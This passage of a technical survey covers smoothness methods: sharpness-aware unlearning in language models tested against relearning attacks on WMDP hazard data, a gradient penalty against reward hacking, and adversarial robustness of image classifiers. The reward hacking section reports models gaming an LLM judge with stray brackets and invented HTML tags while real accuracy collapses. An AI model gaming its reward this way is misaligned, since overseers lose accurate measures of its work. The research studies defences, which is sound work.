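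Fan and colleagues provide some evidence against this concern. They plot the ordinary log loss on the forget set around each unlearned model, and the surface looks much flatter with smoothing. But the plots cover only two random directions out of billions, so they may not show how the loss changes along the gradient, which is the direction an attacker follows.

Smoothing also helped against the adversarial prompts described in the previous section, although smoothness may not be the direct cause. The prompts made plain NPO much less effective, but NPO with SAM or weight noise lost no effectiveness.

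### Longer attacks

In their strongest WMDP attacks, Fan and colleagues show the model 60 examples in total. Their attacks on models made to forget books or news articles use more samples, but no more than 600. SAM did worse when other researchers tested it against longer fine-tuning.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested SAM with eight values of ρ on small models that had to forget Korean or multiplication and division. SAM's resistance weakened considerably when the attack grew from 40 steps to 500. Another method, which uses weight noise to destroy leftover knowledge rather than to smooth the loss, resisted better. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise to them, and then trains the damaged network to copy the outputs of the undamaged one. This method's advantage over the others was less clear on WMDP, with a larger model and proportionally less retraining.

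*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) included NPO with SAM among its baselines and attacked them by fine-tuning on WMDP biology data for up to 510 steps. Some of the unlearning methods slowed the attack at small learning rates, but none prevented it once the attacker searched a wide enough range of learning rates.

The simple model of relearning shows why the learning rate matters so much. The speed of the attack depends on the product ηk, so an attacker can make up for a tenfold cut in curvature by raising the learning rate tenfold. The limit on the learning rate comes from the steepest direction, because gradient descent diverges there once ηk exceeds 2. Flattening the attacker's loss equally in all directions therefore gives no protection against someone who tunes the learning rate. What slows such an attacker is a large ratio between the highest and lowest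 curvature, known as the condition number. (Adam's separate scaling of each weight's steps can partly undo this too.)

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) extends NPO with terms based on the condition number and a term that favours plateaus. With Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions, unlearning effectiveness after relearning on 60 samples was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for plain NPO. Fan and colleagues reported 0.45 for SAM with the same model and number of samples. The new method looks promising, but relearning on 60 samples is a short attack.

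Xiao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of SAM under long attacks. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for 100 epochs on 80% of the forget set and measured accuracy on questions about the other 20%. For biology, the attack used about 35,000 sentences, counting repeats. The table gives accuracy after the attack, in per cent. Lower is better, and guessing gives 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity.

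| Unlearning method | Biology | Biology, with SAM | Cyber | Cyber, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 66.7 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| RMU | 49.8 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 47.6 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.2 | 28.5 |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of certain layers on the forget set until they no longer resemble the originals. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes the dominant directions from each weight update.

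With NPO, the method in Fan and colleagues' main experiment, SAM made almost no lasting difference. The attack restored nearly all the biology knowledge and all the cybersecurity knowledge. SAM helped with some of the other methods. Across six unlearning methods and three datasets, it lowered accuracy after the attack in 14 of 18 comparisons, though by less than 1.5 points in six of them. The largest reduction, from 47.6% to 33.0%, came with a 6.5-point drop in MMLU accuracy.

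Xiao and colleagues call SAM's improvements limited and inconsistent, which is fair for NPO and RMU but somewhat harsh overall. The 28.5% in the bottom row is the best cybersecurity result in their comparison, ahead of the 31.6% for their own method. However, the figures for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity exactly match figures in the results for the third dataset, so one set is probably a copying error.

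CIR helped more than SAM when combined with MLP Breaking. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that, under some assumptions, the updates CIR leaves in place lie in directions where the attacker's loss has low curvature, so relearning reverses them slowly. SAM is meant to flatten the loss around the unlearned model, whereas CIR selects weight changes that are already hard to undo.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports difficulty getting NPO with SAM to work as a baseline after a small search over settings. This suggests that SAM isn't easy to add to an existing method, but it is little evidence of how well a carefully tuned version would resist an attack.

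### Images and multimodal models

In image classifiers, the benefit of smoothing also varies with the unlearning method. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned CIFAR-100 networks on the whole forget set for one epoch. Adding adaptive SAM reduced the resulting rise in accuracy on forgotten images from 8.6 points to 8.5 for one method and from 13.1 points to 8.3 for another.

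*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends SAM-based unlearning to models that describe images, to remove object hallucinations, where a model mentions things not in the picture. The paper compares its method, SARE, with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that uses similar losses without SAM. SARE applies the worst-case weight change only to the loss on hallucinated descriptions and computes the losses that preserve good descriptions at the ordinary weights.

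The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image. The relearning attack uses 140 samples. The fine-tuning column refers to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model and method | No attack | Relearning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
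| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Before unlearning, the rates were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl. Relearning therefore cancelled nearly all of EFUF's effect on LLaVA and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, relearning raised SARE's rate by 8.5 points and EFUF's by 15.5, so SARE's benefit on that model was real but partial.

SARE also starts from a lower rate, so some of its advantage after the attack comes from better initial unlearning. When Fang and colleagues use adversarial prompts and ask yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, SARE scores slightly below EFUF on both models, with 67.7% against 68.5% on LLaVA. The fine-tuning attacks are short too, but the result is still useful because developers routinely fine-tune such models on modest amounts of data without meaning to undo the unlearning.

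### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning scores a language model's replies and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, or proxy reward, only approximates what the developer wants. It may come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, a fixed rule that checks the answer, or another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to write replies that score well without being good.

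The usual defence is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This keeps replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the average proxy reward J with respect to the weights φ. Training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|_2^2 .$$

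### From flat optima to accurate rewards

The argument for this penalty is that it steers training towards flat maxima, where a small change in the weights barely changes the reward. Such a change produces slightly different replies, so at a flat maximum the proxy reward must be similar for neighbouring replies. If good replies and their close neighbours are about equally good, a proxy reward that changes sharply between them must be wrong.

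The third step has a precise form. Reward models usually assume that people prefer one reply to another with probability s(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, so two replies within a distance δ differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the share of reply pairs that are this close but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, with K greater than Lδ. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

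$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P .$$

With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the proxy reward implies that people would prefer one reply at least 95% of the time, although the true figure can't exceed 62%. If 10% of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

This is a lower bound, so removing the sharp pairs eliminates one source of error but doesn't by itself make the reward accurate. For example, a proxy that gives every reply the same score has no sharp pairs, but it can't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

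Ackermann and colleagues looked for the predicted link between flatness and reward model accuracy in a summarisation task, where a second, stronger reward model served as the ground truth. They trained with a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference model to the current model. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell. As it fell, the reward became less sensitive to weight changes, and the reward model became more accurate on the language model's replies. This pattern fits the theory, but all these quantities change together during training, so it doesn't establish that flatness causes the accuracy.

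With the resets, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters also beat the reference summaries more often, 78.1% of the time compared with 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Weakening the KL penalty without resets did not match this.

### The update and its results

To apply the penalty directly, Ackermann and colleagues treat −J as the loss. They compute its gradient g₁, shift the weights by εg₁, and compute the gradient g₂ there. The update then uses

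$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is the same kind of mixture of two gradients that Zhao and colleagues use for image classifiers, with α = γ/(2ε), except that the shift here is proportional to the gradient instead of having a fixed length. In principle, the shifted model should generate new replies for computing the second gradient, but reusing the first set worked well enough. Ackermann and colleagues shift only the model's main layers and clip the gradients for stability.

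The next table compares the penalty with a KL penalty and with no regulariser, on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For preference training, it gives the percentage of the model's replies that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to reference replies. For mathematics, it gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Reward during training | Parameters | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
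|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (preferences) | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model (preferences) | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model (preferences) | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule (mathematics) | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule (mathematics) | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge (mathematics) | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
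| Model as judge (mathematics) | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty performs best in every row, with the largest margin where the reward is easiest to exploit. The judge in the last two rows was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct answer. Without a regulariser, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, so its scores kept rising while real accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as this hacking began.

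The penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. With the judge and the penalty, the two models reached 41.0% and 67.8%, below the 52.1% and 72.9% they reached with the rule and no regulariser.

The small differences in preference training are less certain. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences that trained the reward model and also judged the results, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1 Nano rather than with people. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty had its clearest advantage when the reward model was inaccurate, while periodic resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

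When the reward is a fixed rule, the model has less to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues found that unregularised training focused too much on a bonus for correct formatting. With the gradient penalty, the model earned slightly less of that bonus but gave more correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline as a form of reward hacking, but a small drop under a reward that checks for the right answer could equally be ordinary overfitting.

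### Limits of the argument

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their theory. It assumes that replies are points in a continuous space and that the model chooses among them with Gaussian randomness, but language models produce discrete words. It also requires a distance measure under which nearby replies have similar true rewards. This is plausible for the quality of a summary, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

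More seriously, the penalty may favour a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. They did not see this in their experiments, which used models of at most 3 billion parameters. They warn, however, that the penalty could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading.

This could happen because the training gradient depends on how much each reply's score differs from the average score for the same prompt. If every reply to a prompt fools the judge equally well, all the differences are zero, and so are the gradient and the penalty.

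## What does smoothness cost in accuracy and computation?

For image classifiers, most smoothness methods lower accuracy on clean images, take extra computation, or both. These drawbacks are hard to compare across methods because most papers test mainly their own method, with their own perturbation budget and measure of robustness.

### Why published scores don't compare

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has 74% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and an adversarially trained Swin transformer has 56% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels. The two budgets allow very different attacks, so these figures don't show that smoothing is the better defence.

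As in the earlier sections, converting between the two norms means multiplying or dividing by √d, where d is the number of coordinates:

| Dataset | Coordinates | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change it allows | ℓ∞ budget inside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels a side | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.33/255 |

The attacks on the Swin transformer can therefore be 12 times as large in ℓ2 norm as the changes that the certificate covers. However, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of 127 levels in a single coordinate, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so neither budget contains the other. The 74% is certified for ℓ∞ attacks of up to a third of a level, but not for attacks of 4 levels.

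Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since an image without a certificate may still be safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Comparing one method's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack therefore favours the second method, even when the budgets match.

### Experiments with a common protocol

A few papers compare several of the methods by training the same network with each and testing with the same attack. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. It includes its own low-curvature design, described in the section on curvature regularisation. The adversarial training used three-step attacks of length 0.1. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at two budgets, the average gradient norm, the average Hessian norm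 (the largest curvature in any direction) and the time per epoch.

| Training | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | Gradient | Hessian | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 19.7 | 6,062 | 100 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 8.9 | 777 | 270 |
| CURE | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 8.9 | 979 | 500 |
| Low-curvature design | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 22.0 | 1,144 | 160 |
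| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 9.9 | 154 | 350 |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 8.0 | 501 | 500 |

The gradient penalty and CURE, the curvature penalty, give almost the same robustness, but CURE takes nearly twice as long. Surprisingly, the gradient penalty also lowers curvature slightly more than CURE does. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this happens because part of the loss's Hessian is built from the Jacobian of the class scores and so shrinks along with the gradient. The penalties target different terms of the Taylor expansion, but each reduced both terms in this experiment.

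The low-curvature design alone cut the Hessian norm to a fifth but did not reduce the gradient, and it raised robust accuracy at 0.2 by less than 2 points. With the gradient penalty added, it came within 2.3 points of adversarial training.

These budgets are tiny, since an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 on images of this size covers ℓ∞ changes of less than one intensity level. Their small size probably explains why no method lost a full percentage point of clean accuracy.

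In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison using ten-step PGD attacks. (This is not the Yang group that matched noise distributions to norms.) They used the usual budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 levels on Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
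|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 88.5% | 62.1% |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 93.4% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

Here adversarial training is about twice as robust as either penalty on CIFAR-10, but the penalties do far worse than in the papers that proposed or developed them. Qin and colleagues reached 51% to 53% robust accuracy with local linearity regularisation at the same budget, and Finlay and Oberman reached 41.3% with a gradient penalty. Yang and colleagues were not trying to get the best performance from any method. Their local linearity network kept 91.4% clean accuracy, so its penalty was probably too weak. A shared protocol can still favour some methods over others. Adversarial training comes first in both comparisons,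 but the size of its lead depends heavily on the settings.

For noise against a gradient penalty, the best evidence comes from Finlay and Oberman, who used randomized smoothing to certify their penalised CIFAR-10 network. These are the certified accuracies at several ℓ2 radii, beside published results for networks trained for smoothing:

| Base network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
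| Ordinary | 10% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 53% | 37% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 60% | 43% | 23% | 14% | 10% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 74% | 57% | 38% | 29% | 19% |

The penalised network's certified accuracy is fairly close to the noise-trained network's at small radii, but from a radius of 1.0 onwards it stays at exactly 10%, the score a classifier would get by giving every noisy image the same label. The gradient penalty probably doesn't help at all at the noise levels needed for large radii.

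None of these experiments includes all three input-space methods, so there is no direct three-way ranking.

### Computation during training

Computation can be conveniently measured in passes through the network, forward or backward. Ordinary training takes 2 passes per training step, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the weight gradient. Each step of a PGD attack adds 2 more, so adversarial training with k attack steps takes 2(k + 1) passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes for a gradient penalty with double backpropagation.

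They also timed the methods on a Swin transformer with eight GPUs. A batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the gradient penalty and 2.94 with three-step adversarial training, almost exactly in proportion to the pass counts. The next table extends the count to other methods. Its measured ratios come from the Swin transformer, the ResNet-18 of Srinivas and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 network of Finlay and Oberman, who use a finite difference.

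| Training | Passes per step | Relative to ordinary | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or with Gaussian noise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 2 | |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 8 | 4 | 3.9 to 5 |
| CURE | about 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Local linearity, 2 search steps | about 11 | 5.5 | |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 16 | 8 | 5.3 to 5.9 |
| Adversarial, 10 steps | 22 | 11 | |
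| Adversarial, 30 steps | 62 | 31 | |

The pass counts for CURE and local linearity regularisation are estimates. CURE differentiates through two input gradients instead of one, so it takes twice the gradient penalty's 5 passes. Local linearity regularisation differentiates through one input gradient and adds 2 passes for each search step and 2 for the loss at the point the search finds. Its estimate is roughly consistent with the ImageNet training times reported by Qin and colleagues, which were 7 hours for their method and 36 hours for thirty-step adversarial training.

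Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count 2 backward passes for CURE and about 10 for a strong attack, but they leave out the passes needed to differentiate CURE's penalty with respect to the weights. Srinivas and colleagues timed CURE and found it as slow as three-step adversarial training. CURE has a clearer advantage over training with ten-step attacks. If an ordinary trained network is already available, CURE's 20 epochs of fine-tuning take only about half as many passes as training an ordinary network for 200 epochs.

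Single-step adversarial training is a faster way to get some robustness than the gradient penalty because it takes fewer passes through the network, although its robustness can collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

### Computation during prediction

Randomized smoothing adds computation at prediction rather than in training. Training with Gaussian noise takes no more passes than ordinary training, but each prediction takes at least 100 forward passes and each certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000. All the other methods predict with a single forward pass.

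Adversarially training a network on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 100 epochs, at 8 passes per image in each epoch, takes about a billion passes. Certifying 10,000 images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes about as many. A defence that runs on millions of images would therefore use far more computation on smoothing than any of these training methods could save.

The better smoothed classifiers also need more computation in training. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, with ten attack steps and four noisy copies, takes 88 passes through the network. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound avoid smoothing's extra computation at prediction time. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues keep a weight matrix orthogonal with at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

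### How accurate are the best robust networks?

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. A copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking from about 2024 appears in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website. The top network had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy at 8 levels, and the second had 93.25% and 70.69%. Newer entries may have overtaken them.

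Both networks are large and were trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, a thousand for every original training image. Without extra data, the adversarially trained networks described so far reached at most 87% clean accuracy and about 54% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. More data and larger networks have therefore raised both figures together. The leading network's clean accuracy is only one or two percentage points below that of the ordinary networks in the earlier experiments, but an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same extra images, would presumably be more accurate than those earlier ones.

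Networks trained with smoothness penalties reach about 40% to 53% robust accuracy, far below this standard. But none of them were trained on 50 million extra images, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method.

On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list public networks with and without adversarial training. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4 levels.

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Points lost | Robust |
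|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 64.0% | 12.4 | 35.0% |
| Swin, base size | 84.8% | 76.9% | 8.0 | 56.2% |
| Swin, large | 86.1% | 78.5% | 7.6 | 59.6% |

The more accurate networks lose less accuracy, though they also had newer training recipes. The drop is still large enough to matter in most applications, where nearly all images have not been attacked.

### A case where robustness conflicts with accuracy

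In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) construct a classification problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might equal the label 95% of the time, while each of 1,000 weak features might equal 0.1 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

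A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of the weak features' average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.1 to −0.1, so that the average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

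No classifier can avoid this conflict. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unattacked example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so any classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify at least 80% of them correctly. It can then correctly classify at most 20% of the attacked examples that have a correct strong feature, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

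The proof assumes that the attacker can reverse the meaning of every weak feature and that the last few points of accuracy depend on those features. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that photographs have this structure.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets don't have this structure, because images of different classes are far apart compared with the attacks. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class:

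| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Attack budget | Training distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every case, the distance between images of different classes is more than twice the largest perturbation allowed, so attacks on two such images can't reach the same point.

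If the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At an image of class A, A's score is 0 and the others are at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by up to r changes each score by at most 1, so A's score is still at most 1 and the others are at least 1, and no other class can overtake A. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27 levels on the 255-level pixel scale, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

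The argument is weak because the theorem's classifier relies on the "nearest possible image" in each class. Finding it requires knowing every image that could belong to the class, whereas a real classifier must learn from a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on samples don't prove that the classes are separated across the whole distribution, but they still conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic.

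That conclusion is too strong, because a dataset drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two examples with 1,000 noisy features nearly always differ a lot in at least one feature. In the version above, even the closest of a billion pairs from opposite classes would typically differ by about 3 in some feature, compared with an attack budget of 0.2. Yet no classifier for that distribution can be both 99% accurate and robust. Separation in a sample shows that the benchmark images themselves don't conflict, but not that a network could learn the robust classifier from the training set.

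Their experiments give better evidence that learning is the limiting factor. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, dropout improved only clean accuracy. The RobustBench results also suggest that much of the observed accuracy loss comes from too little data.

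### Which sensitivity does a classifier need?

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest why some smoothness may not reduce accuracy. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, so most small changes to an image produce something that isn't a natural image. Many of the changes that do produce a natural image affect only the background. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier points only in directions that carry information about the class.

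A network can therefore become insensitive in all other directions without losing accuracy. But gradient penalties and Gaussian noise apply equally in all directions, so if they are strong enough, they also suppress the sensitivity the network needs to tell classes apart. The paper uses experiments with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training to distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy differently.

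This fits the small loss of accuracy at small budgets and the larger loss at 8 levels. The theory works best when an image divides cleanly into an object and an irrelevant background. With many classes, the background often helps to identify the object, so it is no longer irrelevant.

### Does smoothness need more parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why robust networks may have to be large. To fit n training examples exactly, a model needs roughly n parameters. They prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the input. More precisely, a model with p parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

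$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the parameters halves the lower limit.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of distributions such as high-dimensional Gaussians. It means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost every input drawn from the distribution. The chance that one fixed such function matches n noisy labels is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

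CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 154 million. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt network. These figures are probably far too high for real images, because the relevant dimension is the number of ways images actually vary, and nobody knows that number exactly.

Hu and colleagues found that LipNeXt kept improving as they scaled it up to billions of parameters, whereas earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks mostly had at most 32 million and stopped improving early. We would expect this if size were a bottleneck. But LipNeXt's design also differs from the earlier ones, and a larger network won't necessarily reach the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant.

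The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any natural image. It applies only to networks that memorise label noise, which good accuracy on new images doesn't require. Multiplying n by a thousand makes smooth memorisation much harder, yet the networks trained on extra images for the RobustBench results are both more accurate and more robust. A network that can't memorise the wrong labels has to learn what the images of a class have in common.
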